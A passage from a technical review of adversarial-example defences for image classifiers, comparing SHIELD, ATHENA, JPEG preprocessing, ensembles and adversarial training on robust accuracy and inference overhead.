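| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83% | 74.36% | 74.43% | 45.12% | 55.18% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.34% | 67.32% | 55.81% | 62.43% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.05% | 70.42% | 70.44% | 51.06% | 60.09% |
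| Total variation, weight 10 | 69.14% | 68.74% | 68.69% | 53.56% | 62.40% |

Mild JPEG compression in front of one ordinary network did about 2.5 percentage points better against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool than SHIELD did with four networks. The SHIELD paper's best-known claim, that its methods eliminate up to 98% of attacks, also comes from plain JPEG. The 98% is the share of the network's original accuracy that JPEG restored under DeepFool, where SHIELD restored 95%.

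SHIELD was more accurate than the best JPEG setting against the two attacks that use the whole perturbation budget, by 3.5 points under FGSM and 3.1 points under iterated FGSM. It also kept more accuracy on clean images than JPEG at quality 20. Retraining probably accounts for much of this advantage, since Das and colleagues found that it could add more than seven points under large perturbations.

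Das and colleagues also retrained eight networks, each for a different compression quality from 20 to 90, and combined them in two ways. In the larger ensemble, every network classified the image at all eight qualities, for 64 votes. In the smaller one, each network classified only the version at its own quality, for eight votes. The larger ensemble performed almost no better than the smaller one.

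| Votes | No attack | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 73.90% | 67.72% | 60.13% | 49.84% |
| 8 | 73.54% | 67.06% | 59.86% | 49.40% |
| 4 (SHIELD) | 72.11% | 66.30% | 59.29% | 48.63% |

At 4/255, using 64 votes instead of four took 16 times as many network runs and improved accuracy by 0.84 points. If each vote were right 56% of the time, roughly the accuracy of plain JPEG at quality 20, and the errors were independent, a majority of 64 would be right about 80% of the time. The networks must therefore have failed largely on the same images. Four votes are clearly the better choice, though the same results raise the question of whether one retrained network would have been enough.

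The random blocks also did not improve accuracy when Das and colleagues tried them with two other networks, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101, without retraining or a vote. In nine of ten comparisons, the best single JPEG quality gave higher accuracy than random blocks. These comparisons favour plain JPEG because the researchers picked its best quality after seeing the results. The randomness should matter only against an attacker who knows about the compression, and the 2018 experiments did not include one.

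### Three milliseconds, without the networks

Das and colleagues timed the preprocessing of the 50,000 images on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013.

| Operation | 50,000 images | Average per image |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 20 to 80 | 77 to 107 s | 1.5 to 2.1 ms |
| SHIELD's random blocks | 150 s | 3.0 ms |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 1,102 s | 22.0 ms |
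| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 3,178 s | 63.6 ms |
| Total variation denoising | 1,723 to 2,049 s | 34.5 to 41.0 ms |

The times leave out reading the images from disk and, more importantly, the four runs of ResNet-50. At the 5 ms per image that Räber and colleagues measured for ResNet50 on a graphics card, four runs in turn would take 20 ms. With 3 ms for compression, the total would be 23 ms, an overhead factor of 4.6. Four cards working in parallel would bring it down to about 8 ms, plus the time to distribute the image and count the votes. On the processor where Mukta and colleagues timed ResNet50 at 844 ms, four runs would take 3.4 seconds, and the compression would hardly register. (These totals combine times from different machines, so they are only rough.)

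The random blocks take longer than plain JPEG because the software compresses the whole picture at all four qualities and then assembles the result from the pieces. Four separate runs of the JPEG software would have taken 361 seconds. SHIELD's version took 150 seconds, possibly because it used TensorFlow, a different library that can spread work over several cores.

JPEG's speed advantage over the median filter may also be due more to the software than to the methods themselves. Both timings used version 5.0 of the Pillow library, and in Iglovikov's benchmark the speed of a pipeline with a median filter depended heavily on the version of Pillow. Das and colleagues, two of whom worked at Intel, report that a video circuit built into Intel processors performs JPEG compression up to 24 times faster than ordinary software. That would bring one compression below 0.1 ms, but it would not speed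 up the four network runs.

### The designers attack their own defence

Shin and Song's differentiable JPEG and the BPDA attack already existed in 2018, but Das and colleagues doubted that either would defeat SHIELD. BPDA treats compression as if it left the image unchanged, which they thought was a poor approximation at low JPEG quality. They were unsure whether differentiable JPEG would work against the random blocks.

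Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, tested this directly. Five of the six researchers had worked on SHIELD. They averaged the class scores over all four networks and all four qualities:

F(x) = (1/16) · Σ_M Σ_q f_M(JPEG_q(x)).

Here f_M(·) gives the scores of network M, and JPEG_q is the differentiable version of JPEG at quality q. The attack looks for a perturbation that works when the whole image is compressed at any one of the four qualities. Such a perturbation usually also works when the quality varies from block to block, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which block will receive which quality. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 blocks and thus 4⁷⁸⁴ possible combinations of qualities, but the attacker needs only 16 gradients per step.

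The attack used twenty steps of targeted PGD with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The target for each image was the label to which the ensemble gave the lowest probability, which made the task hard. SHIELD classified 17 of the attacked images correctly and gave 643 the target label. The attack takes 320 gradient calculations per image, or about three seconds at 10 ms each.

The same study measured how much protection secrecy gives.

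| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The type of network, but nothing of the defence | 38.1% |
| The type of network and the defence, but none of the weights | 21.4% |
| The defence and one of the four networks | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

In the third case, the attacker trained four substitute networks on compressed images and attacked those. This worked almost as well as having access to one of the real networks, so keeping the weights secret protects SHIELD much less than the 2018 results suggest. Cornelius and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic, because the known defences are few enough for an attacker to try them all.

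When the attacker had no access to the weights, most of the images were misclassified, but none received the label the attacker intended. This protection is useful in a system that identifies people, where an attacker may want to pass for a particular person. It is less useful in a car that has to recognise a stop sign, where almost any wrong label could be dangerous.

The substitute attack is also one of the few tests that show what the vote itself contributed. The best of SHIELD's four networks classified 19.8% of the attacked images correctly on its own, compared with 21.4% for the vote. On unaltered images, the figures were 60.3% and 63.3%. With only 1,000 images, the 1.6-point difference under attack could easily be chance.

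The gap between uninformed and informed attackers has not gone away. *Derailing Denoising Trajectories of Flow-Matching VLAs with Adversarial Patch Attack* (2026) describes an attack on networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. JPEG at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, but it rose to 28.7% when the attacker included JPEG in the calculation. That was still well below the rate without JPEG. (The attack is called DRIFT, but it has no connection with the four-filter defence of the same name.)

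### Four networks with the same parent

SHIELD's four networks started as copies of the same network. Cornelius and colleagues suspected this gave them shared weaknesses, so they trained four new ones from scratch, again on images compressed at the four qualities. To compare two networks, they rescaled every layer, put each network's weights in one long list, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The result is 1 for identical networks and 0 for unrelated weights.

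| Ensemble | Average similarity | Accuracy, full knowledge | Images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from one network | 0.64 | 1.7% | 64.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 0.42 | 2.2% | 48.9% |

Networks with similar weights tend to respond to the same changes in an image, so one perturbation can push them all towards the same wrong label. When the four networks are less similar, the attacker has to find a perturbation that works on all of them despite their more varied responses. Training from scratch made it harder to force a particular label, but it preserved the correct label on only five more images out of 1,000.

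Weight similarity may not be the whole explanation even for the lower targeted success rate. The new ensemble also had a higher clean accuracy, 77% compared with 63.3%, so the two ensembles differed in more than their correlation. The cosine is also a crude measure of similarity between networks. Reordering a network's internal channels, together with their connections, can change the cosine but leaves every output the same. A direct measure would be how often the same perturbation fools both networks.

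### An accidental crop

Cornelius noticed that his adversarial images failed against the published SHIELD code but worked against another implementation with the same compression and networks. The published code cropped every image to its central part before classification. Cropping is common in training, but Das and colleagues had left it on by mistake during testing, and their attacks did not account for it.

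Cropping an image removes the perturbation at its edges. If the software then enlarges the centre to the network's input size, as is usual, the rest of the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels the attacker computed it for. The crop was therefore an unintended fourth part of SHIELD. Cornelius and colleagues write that it contributed significantly to the robustness reported in 2018, but they don't quantify the contribution. They left the crop out of their own experiments, which may be one reason why SHIELD's clean accuracy was lower in 2019 (63.3%) than in 2018 (72.11%).

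The 2018 accuracies therefore do not reliably measure what random compression, retraining and voting achieve. The comparison of 64, 8 and 4 votes is more reliable if all three used the same crop.

### A quantisation table for networks

*Countering Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Gao, 2021) follows SHIELD's plan but changes the compression. It compresses the red, green and blue channels directly instead of converting them to brightness and colour. At large quantisation steps, this nearly doubled the share of adversarial images that the network classified correctly. Zhang and Gao then retrain several networks at different levels of compression, with random noise added to the images, and combine the networks into an ensemble.

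Zhang and Gao's quantisation table has two step sizes, 16 and 50. They measured how strongly each of JPEG's 64 wave patterns varies in photographs and in perturbations, then assigned the step of 16 to patterns that carry relatively little of the perturbation and 50 to the rest. They derive the smaller step from a perturbation budget of about one level per pixel, which can change a coefficient by at most 8, so a step of 16 would round every such change away.

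That derivation works only if the original coefficient is already a multiple of 16. A coefficient of 7 rounds to 0, but an attacker can make it round to 16 by raising it by little more than 1. A quantization table designed for networks may remove more of a perturbation made without accounting for that table, but attackers can still push coefficients past a rounding threshold, as they can with ordinary JPEG.

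### ATHENA's 22 and 72 members

*ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) preprocesses the images differently for each network in the ensemble, whereas SHIELD used the same kind of preprocessing for all its networks. Each member of the ensemble, called a "weak defence", applies one transformation and classifies the result with a network trained on images transformed in the same way. The transformations include rotations, shifts, filters, added noise and JPEG compression. The ensembles had up to 72 members for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 22 for CIFAR-100.

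They expected a perturbation that survives one transformation to fail under another. To measure how well members complement each other, they used

ψ = minᵢ |Sᵢ| − |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_K|,

where Sᵢ is the set of images that member i classifies correctly. The score is high if even the weakest member gets many images right but few images are right for all members. Against one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-100, the worst of five random ensembles misclassified 50% of images with two members and 26% with fourteen. But ψ is a doubtful guide to why, because the number of images that every member gets right can only fall or stay the same as members are added. The score therefore tends to rise with the size of the ensemble.

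The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100 for attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| What the attacker knows | Attack | Images ATHENA misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Only the undefended network | iterated FGSM, budget 0.01 | 42% |
| Only the undefended network | JSMA, which changes a few sensitive pixels | 34.64% |
| ATHENA's labels for up to 5,000 images | substitute network, budget 0.01 | 7.84% |
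| ATHENA's labels for up to 5,000 images | substitute network, larger budget | 60.24% |
| All members and transformations | combined FGSM steps, small limit | 7.4% |
| All members and transformations | combined FGSM steps, large limit | 71.8% |

The vote did help against attackers who didn't know about it. Under JSMA, a single member picked at random misclassified 52.25% of images, compared with 34.64% for the average of all 22. The help was smaller against substitute networks, which Meng and colleagues tested on a 12-member version. The same kind of attack fooled the undefended network on 11.44% of images at the small budget and 72.24% at the larger one. (The paper gives the larger budget as both 0.05 and 0.1.)

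ATHENA better resisted HopSkipJump, another black-box attack. HopSkipJump submits thousands of slightly different images and uses only the returned labels to search for ever smaller changes that still fool the classifier. The changes it found against ATHENA were between 1.4 and 16 times as large as those against the undefended network, depending on the number of submissions.

The full-knowledge results can't be an accurate measure of robustness. Under the "small limit", which allows a change equal to 5% of the image's overall magnitude (typically about 6 levels per pixel value), only 7.4% of attacked images were misclassified. Yet iterated FGSM, using no information about ATHENA, fooled it on 42% of images with a change of less than 3 levels. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those same images, so the published white-box attack must have been weak.

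The attack that Meng and colleagues used on ATHENA picks one member that still classifies the image correctly, adds an FGSM step computed for that member, and repeats this until enough members are wrong or the change to the image reaches the allowed limit. Each step ignores the effect on the other members, whereas Cornelius and colleagues followed the gradient of all their networks together. Meng and colleagues also tried an attack based on EOT, which averaged over random rotations, shifts and noise, even though most of ATHENA's transformations are fixed and known to a white-box attacker.

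They count the attacker's effort as part of the defence. At the large limit, making an adversarial example took 34 seconds on CIFAR-100, 170 times as long as for the undefended network, and up to 610 seconds on MNIST. As with BaRT, these times do not stop an attacker who needs only one image.

### Twenty-two times the memory

ATHENA's CIFAR-100 version uses a wide ResNet with roughly 36 million parameters. One copy takes about 146 MB, so 22 copies take 3.2 GB, which is manageable on a server but a lot for a camera.

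Meng and colleagues argue that running the members in parallel makes time less of a problem. They compared the time taken by each transformation with that of one run of the undefended network. On CIFAR-100, even the slowest transformation took less time than the network, but on MNIST it took longer because the MNIST network is so small. Combining the outputs took at most about a tenth as long as one network run.

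From these comparisons, we can work out limits on the overhead factor, assuming that each member's network is as fast as the undefended one.

| Dataset | Members | One processor per member | All members in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22 | up to about 2.1 | at least 22 |
| MNIST | 72 | more than 2 | at least 72 |

The parallel figures leave out synchronisation and hold only if 22 or 72 processors can run without slowing each other down. Meng and colleagues measured the CIFAR-100 overhead on a machine with two graphics cards. A system with two cards would have to run at least eleven members in turn on each, unless one card could process several at once without delay. Meng and colleagues suggest using fewer members where time or memory is short, so it matters how many the accuracy requires.

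### Where the robustness comes from

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) divided ATHENA's 72 transformations for MNIST into two groups. Fourteen are reversible: shifts, flips and rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The other 58, which include blurring, compression and added noise, permanently lose information.

A reversible transformation does not hinder an attacker. If an ensemble member flips the image before classifying it, the attacker can flip the image too, compute a perturbation for that member's network and flip the result back. On average, 59.71% of the PGD examples that Liao and colleagues made for one member with a reversible transformation also fooled another.

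The attacker can therefore make adversarial examples for a single member and rely on them transferring to the others. Liao and colleagues ranked the members by how well their adversarial examples transferred, and the network trained on digits shifted to the top left ranked highest. PGD examples made for that network alone, at a budget of 0.3, reduced the accuracy of the majority vote of all fourteen reversible members from 99.70% to 16.74%. Examples made for an ordinary network outside the ensemble reduced it to 33.24%.

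Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool examples hardly transferred between members of the ensemble, and the vote stayed above 97% accurate whichever member they targeted. But both attacks became effective when Liao and colleagues computed a perturbation for every member and combined the perturbations. The most effective combination reduced the vote's accuracy to 15.68% with DeepFool and 62.24% with Carlini–Wagner.

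The experiments varied the ensemble's makeup to test what irreversible transformations and extra members contribute. All of them used PGD examples from the ordinary network, and each random choice of members was repeated five times.

| Members | Majority vote on digits under PGD |
|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 33.24% |
| 14 irreversible | 50.81% |
| 28 irreversible | 51.22% |
| 42 irreversible | 47.54% |
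| 56 irreversible | 48.92% |
| 14 reversible and 56 irreversible | 45.08% |

Changing the kind of transformation made a difference of 17.6 percentage points, while using four times as many irreversible members made no difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes mainly from the irreversible transformations rather than from combining many networks. On a set of clothing pictures, the accuracy of every mix fell to between 9% and 13%, close to guessing among ten classes, so that experiment provides little evidence about the best number of members.

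Their conclusion about the vote is slightly too strong. A single irreversible member, picked at random from the group of fourteen, scored 36.68% on the digits, compared with 50.81% for the vote. This comparison is weak because single-member scores range from 33% to 55% across the mixes with no pattern. Still, together with the improvement Meng and colleagues saw between two and fourteen members, it suggests that the first few members help and that the benefit then levels off.

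Even the 50% is an upper bound, because Liao and colleagues did not adapt their attack to the irreversible transformations. They considered it impossible to carry a perturbation back through an operation that destroys information. BPDA approximates the operation's gradient, so it doesn't need to reverse the operation. Cornelius and colleagues had already computed gradients through four levels of JPEG and four networks at once.

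## How do these defences compare with one robustly trained model?

Adversarial training is finished before the system is deployed, so a defence that adds running time to every classification is worthwhile only if it outperforms an adversarially trained network.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attack:

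min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ. The maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation δ within the budget, and minimising over θ gives the weights for which this loss is lowest. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of PGD. For each batch, the program perturbs the images to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

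For the earlier "stop sign" classifier, the worst perturbation at 8/255 lowers the score from +2.0 to −2.72. Suppose 15,000 of its 150,528 weights supply 1.5 of the original score and the other 135,528 supply 0.5. Setting those other weights to zero lowers the original score to +1.5, but an attack can then lower it by only 0.47 because about a tenth of the weights remain, so the worst-case score is +1.03. Ordinary training keeps the weak evidence because it helps on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training discards it because an attacker can exploit it. Losing this evidence is one reason clean accuracy tends to fall.

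Only training requires computing the maximum. The trained network differs from an ordinary one only in the values of its weights, so each image takes one ordinary run and the overhead factor is 1.

Robust training requires extra computation during training. Seven steps of PGD per batch add seven forward and backward passes, so training needs about eight times the computation. Faster methods use weaker attacks, but they can suddenly produce a network that resists only those attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that otherwise failed in half its runs. With the safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded, and a ResNet-18 kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under a second set of strong attacks, it kept 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for a network trained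 with the slower multi-step method.

### The most robust networks in 2026

The top CIFAR-10 model on *RobustBench* is a WideResNet-94-16, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It was still first in the ranking in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). It has 94 layers and is sixteen times as wide as the basic design. Its layer sizes give a total of about 366 million parameters and about 53 billion multiplications to classify an image 32 pixels wide. The top ImageNet model is Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 200 million parameters, which has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% under AutoAttack at 4/255. *RobustBench* does not list inference times.

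*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the leading CIFAR-10 model, estimates that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In a small test, people scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fitted its original label. Fort's argument that a network may be right to change its label therefore seems to apply to some CIFAR-10 images, but not to most of the errors.

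Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images. On *RobustBench*, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of ImageNet images correctly, while the most robust ResNet-50 classifies 64.02% correctly, and 34.96% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and also finds a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Robust networks can also do worse in fog. In a *RobustBench* example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over many kinds of image corruption, however, adversarial training helps.

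### The equal-computation test

A system with time for a defence that multiplies inference time by k could instead run a robustly trained network that takes k times as long. Let R(c) be the robust accuracy of the best single network with running time c. A defence that raises the running time from c to kc passes the equal-computation test if its robust accuracy is higher than R(kc) at the same budget and its clean accuracy is at least as high. Beating R(c), the robust accuracy available without extra time, is easier and shows much less.

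Three networks on *RobustBench* give a rough idea of how R grows. Gowal and colleagues trained all three in 2021 using the same kind of generated images.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Multiplications per image | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.56 billion | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 5.2 billion | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 38.8 billion | 88.74% | 66.10% |

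Each doubling of computation added about 1.5 percentage points between the two smaller networks and about 0.9 points between the two larger ones. A defence that doubles the running time of a WideResNet-28-10 therefore has to add roughly one point to match a bigger network, and a defence that makes it seven or eight times as long has to add nearly three points.

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to running time. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) reports average times per image on an Nvidia A100 of 0.28 ms for a PreActResNet-18 and 0.38 ms for a WideResNet-28-10. The larger network took only 37% longer despite needing nine times as many multiplications, probably because the smaller one left much of the chip idle. A WideResNet-34-10 took 0.86 ms, more than twice as long as the WideResNet-28-10, with only 27% more multiplications. A proper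 comparison requires timing both options on the same machine.

### Two networks trained as one

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, ran an early version of the test on CIFAR-10. They compared ensembles of two and four WideResNets with single networks, including one whose layers were 1.5 times as wide. This wider network has about 2.25 times as many weights as the standard one, slightly more than the ensemble of two.

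They trained some ensembles as a single network. At each training step, they used seven steps of iterated FGSM to search for a perturbation that raised the loss of the averaged output, then adjusted all the members together. For comparison, they also adversarially trained two networks separately, then averaged them. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Where they report several training runs, the figure is the average of three.

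| System | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 9% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | | | 47% |
| Two networks trained jointly | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Four networks trained jointly | 88% | 52% | |

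The jointly trained pair passed the test by five points and used less computation than the wider network. A separately trained pair did no better than the wider network, so the gain came from joint training. The two ordinary networks seemed to resist 20 steps of PGD, but 500 steps reduced their accuracy to almost zero. They were also no better than one ordinary network against examples transferred from other models (22% compared with 26%).

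Doubling the ensemble again, from two networks to four, hardly helped. Grefenstette and colleagues attacked the four-network ensemble most thoroughly, using a loss that avoids saturated probabilities and adding steps until accuracy stopped falling. Its accuracy under this attack was 49.7%. They did not attack the pair this way, so its 52% may also be a little high.

The members of the larger ensemble were poor classifiers on their own, with clean accuracies of 49.0% to 79.1%, compared with 87.6% for the whole ensemble. The most robust member was 43.9% accurate under attack. Joint training had apparently made the members complementary, so a system that dropped some of them to save time could lose a lot of accuracy.

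Better training has since improved robust accuracy far more than adding the second network did. On *RobustBench*, a single WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues, apparently the same design as the single network that kept 44% accuracy in 2018, keeps 67.73% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained ensemble of three ResNet-50s from 2020 has 51.56% robust accuracy on the same list, while a single ResNet-18 from 2022 reaches 52.48% with about a seventh of the ensemble's computation.

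A second network can be more useful for recovering clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, another entry on the list, combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary ResNet-152. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than that of the best WideResNet-70-16 alone (83.08% compared with 75.22%), and its accuracy under attack is less than one point lower (41.80% compared with 42.66%).

### Several views of the same image

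A defence can also use its extra runs on a single network. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) classified several fixed versions of each image with one robust network and averaged the scores. They used the original, its mirror image, and crops made by adding a four-pixel border and cutting out a region of the original size. These operations all have exact gradients and none is random, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test of them.

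Their main example is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network for changing its output under attack.

| Versions of the image | Passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 84.92% | 53.11% |
| With mirror image | 2 | 85.07% | 54.81% |
| With mirror image, one crop and its mirror image | 4 | 85.13% | 55.19% |
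| With mirror image, three crops and their mirror images | 8 | 85.14% | 55.49% |
| With mirror image, four crops and their mirror images | 10 | 85.13% | 55.49% |

Eight passes through the network give the full gain of 2.38 points, but two passes already give 1.70. Judged by the rough rate of 0.9 to 1.5 points per doubling, adding the mirror image is worth the extra time, while eight passes gain slightly too little to justify theirs.

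A WideResNet-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 allows a closer comparison. With the best set of versions, its robust accuracy rose from 63.29% to 64.55%. A WideResNet-70-16 from the same work needs 7.4 times as much computation as the smaller network, but its robust accuracy on *RobustBench* is 65.87% and its clean accuracy is also higher (91.10% compared with 89.41%). If the best set took eight passes, the larger network is clearly the better choice, because it is more accurate and needs less computation. If the set took only two, averaging is worthwhile, because it needs much less computation than the larger network.

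Other operations can make a robust network less accurate, so the benefits of preprocessing and adversarial training do not simply add up. When Pérez and colleagues added Gaussian blur to the TRADES network, its accuracy under attack fell to between 45.71% and 50.21%, depending on the strength of the blur. Crops also lowered accuracy if the network had not seen crops in training. Räber and colleagues placed the learned codec CRDR in front of eleven robust networks, and it reduced the accuracy of every one.

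### An adjustment that takes no extra time

Singh and colleagues' method, robust feature inference, changes only the last layer of a trained network. It records the outputs of the last hidden layer on the training images and finds the directions uᵢ along which they vary, with a variance of λᵢ in each. For each class c, it scores every direction by

s = λᵢ(β_c · uᵢ)²,

where β_c is the list of last-layer weights for that class. It keeps the highest-scoring directions and removes the rest from the weights. The new layer is the same size as the old one, so the running time does not change.

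Singh and colleagues report that their adjustment raised a robust WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 61.02%. The higher figure cannot be right, because the adjusted network scored only 60.38% under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The gain is therefore at most 0.85 points. The other two methods they tested on this network, a stabilising layer (SODEF) and the anti-adversary defence, both took longer and lowered its robust accuracy.

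### The defences side by side

The table lists the main results. A blank cell means the study reports no measurement, and "everything" means the attacker knows both the network and the defence. Times are averages.

| Defence | Classifier and data | Time or overhead factor | Hardware | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Budget | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1× | | 64.02% | 34.96% | 4/255 | everything |
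| Adversarial training | Swin-L, ImageNet | | | 78.62% | 59.68% | 4/255 | everything |
| JPEG | ResNet50, ImageNet | 8 ms (5 ms without) | RTX 3090 | 70.30% | 65.68% | 4/255 | the classifier only |
| JPEG | ResNet50, ImageNet | 8 ms (5 ms without) | RTX 3090 | 71.02% | 0.26% | 4/255 | everything |
| CRDR, high realism | ResNet50, ImageNet | 4× | RTX 3090 | 62.02% | 19.22% | 4/255 | everything |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | ImageNet | over 7,200× | RTX 3090 | 66.21% | 42.15% | 4/255 | everything |
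| DiffPure | ResNet-v2, ImageNet | 17.07 s | | 67.79% | 36.43% | 4/255 | everything |
| BaRT, five operations | four classifiers, ImageNet | | | | 0% to 9.4% | 4/255 | everything |
| DRIFT | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.4 ms, filters only | | 80.48% | 38.57% | 4/255 | everything |
| SHIELD | four ResNet-50s, ImageNet | 3 ms and four network runs | Intel i7-4770K | 63.3% | 1.7% | 16/255 | everything |
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 ms | A100 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 8/255 | everything |
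| The same, with SODEF | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.73 ms | A100 | 89.68% | 57.23% | 8/255 | everything |
| The same, with anti-adversary | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.97 ms | A100 | 89.69% | 58.70% | 8/255 | everything |
| The same, with robust feature inference | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.38 ms | A100 | 89.60% | at most 60.38% | 8/255 | everything |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 1 pass | | 84.92% | 53.11% | 8/255 | everything |
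| TRADES, eight views | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 8 passes | | 85.14% | 55.49% | 8/255 | everything |
| Two networks trained jointly | WideResNets, CIFAR-10 | 2 passes | | 87% | 52% | 8/255 | everything |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1× | RTX A6000 | 87.05% | 48.02% | 8/255 | everything |
| Efficient Ensemble Defense | pruned ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | 0.54× | RTX A6000 | 86.13% | 48.13% | 8/255 | everything |

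The four WideResNet-28-10 rows are the most comparable because they use the same network, attack and graphics card. The two TRADES rows are also comparable with each other, as are the two ResNet-18 rows.

The ImageNet rows with a budget of 4/255 and an attacker who knows everything allow rougher comparisons, because they come from different studies with different attacks. The ordinary ResNet50 that Räber and colleagues protected was also more accurate to begin with than the one on *RobustBench* (80.64% compared with 76.52%). DRIFT's accuracy was still falling under the strongest attack tested. SHIELD was tested with a budget four times as large, so its 1.7% does not show that it is weaker than CRDR.

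### When one option dominates another

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on running time, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, and better on at least one of them. Nobody who cares only about these three measures would choose the dominated option.

The plain WideResNet-28-10 dominates the same network with SODEF or the anti-adversary defence. It does not dominate robust feature inference, which has 0.09 points lower clean accuracy but is slightly more accurate under attack. Neither TRADES row dominates the other, because the eight passes add some accuracy but take more computation. The Efficient Ensemble Defense is faster than the original ResNet-18 and about as robust, but has slightly lower clean accuracy.

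On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 appears to be better on all three measures than an ordinary one with CRDR in front of it. It takes a quarter of the time, its clean accuracy is two points higher, and its robust accuracy is almost 16 points higher. Räber and colleagues' own comparison was more favourable to CRDR, with 35.88% accuracy under ten steps of PGD compared with 33.20% for an adversarially trained network from 2019. But under 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy falls below that network's 33.20%.

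Diffusion purifiers have higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than the robust ResNet-50, but a much larger network could run in the time they take. A robust ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design that needs only slightly more computation than ResNet-50, has 72.72% clean accuracy and 49.46% under attack on *RobustBench*. It beats Lee and Kim's purifier on both measures at a tiny fraction of the running time. A larger ConvNeXt-B, at 75.90% and 56.14%, also beats the best figures for DiffPure (75.48% and 38.71%). The attacks differ, but the purifiers were tested with less thorough ones, so better tests would probably widen the gap.

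JPEG compression gives higher clean accuracy than the robust ResNet-50, but an attacker who knows about the compression reduces accuracy to almost zero. The robust network is therefore not better on both measures.

### Where retraining is not an option

Adversarial training requires the network's weights, a large set of labelled images and a lot of computing time. A hospital or carmaker may have none of these if it buys a classifier from a supplier that keeps the network closed, but it can still compress or purify images before sending them to the classifier. Räber and colleagues cite this as an advantage of preprocessing, which works with any classifier and requires no retraining.

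A filter is also quick to replace. If attackers learn to defeat one, the operator can install another without changing the network, whereas a newly trained network needs a full round of testing. This advantage may not last long, since an attacker can prepare for several likely filters at once.

Preprocessing works best against attackers who do not know about it. Against such an attacker, an ordinary ResNet-50 with JPEG compression applied to its inputs was more accurate than the robust ResNet-50 is even on unaltered images. But Mukta and colleagues' much poorer results with JPEG suggest that this advantage may not carry over to other networks and attacks.

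Adversarial training also prepares a network mainly for the perturbation budget used in training. Pérez and colleagues tested a smaller TRADES network whose accuracy under the same attack fell from 48.69% at 8/255 to 15.84% at 16/255 and 0.72% at 32/255.

Users of a closed classifier can also average over several views of an image if the classifier returns scores. This method does not need to be kept secret, but it cannot replace robust training. On an ordinary ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under attack from 16.18% to 29.81% on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of only 2/255, and from 0.72% to 1.68% on CIFAR-100.

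## What does added time per image mean in a safety-critical system?

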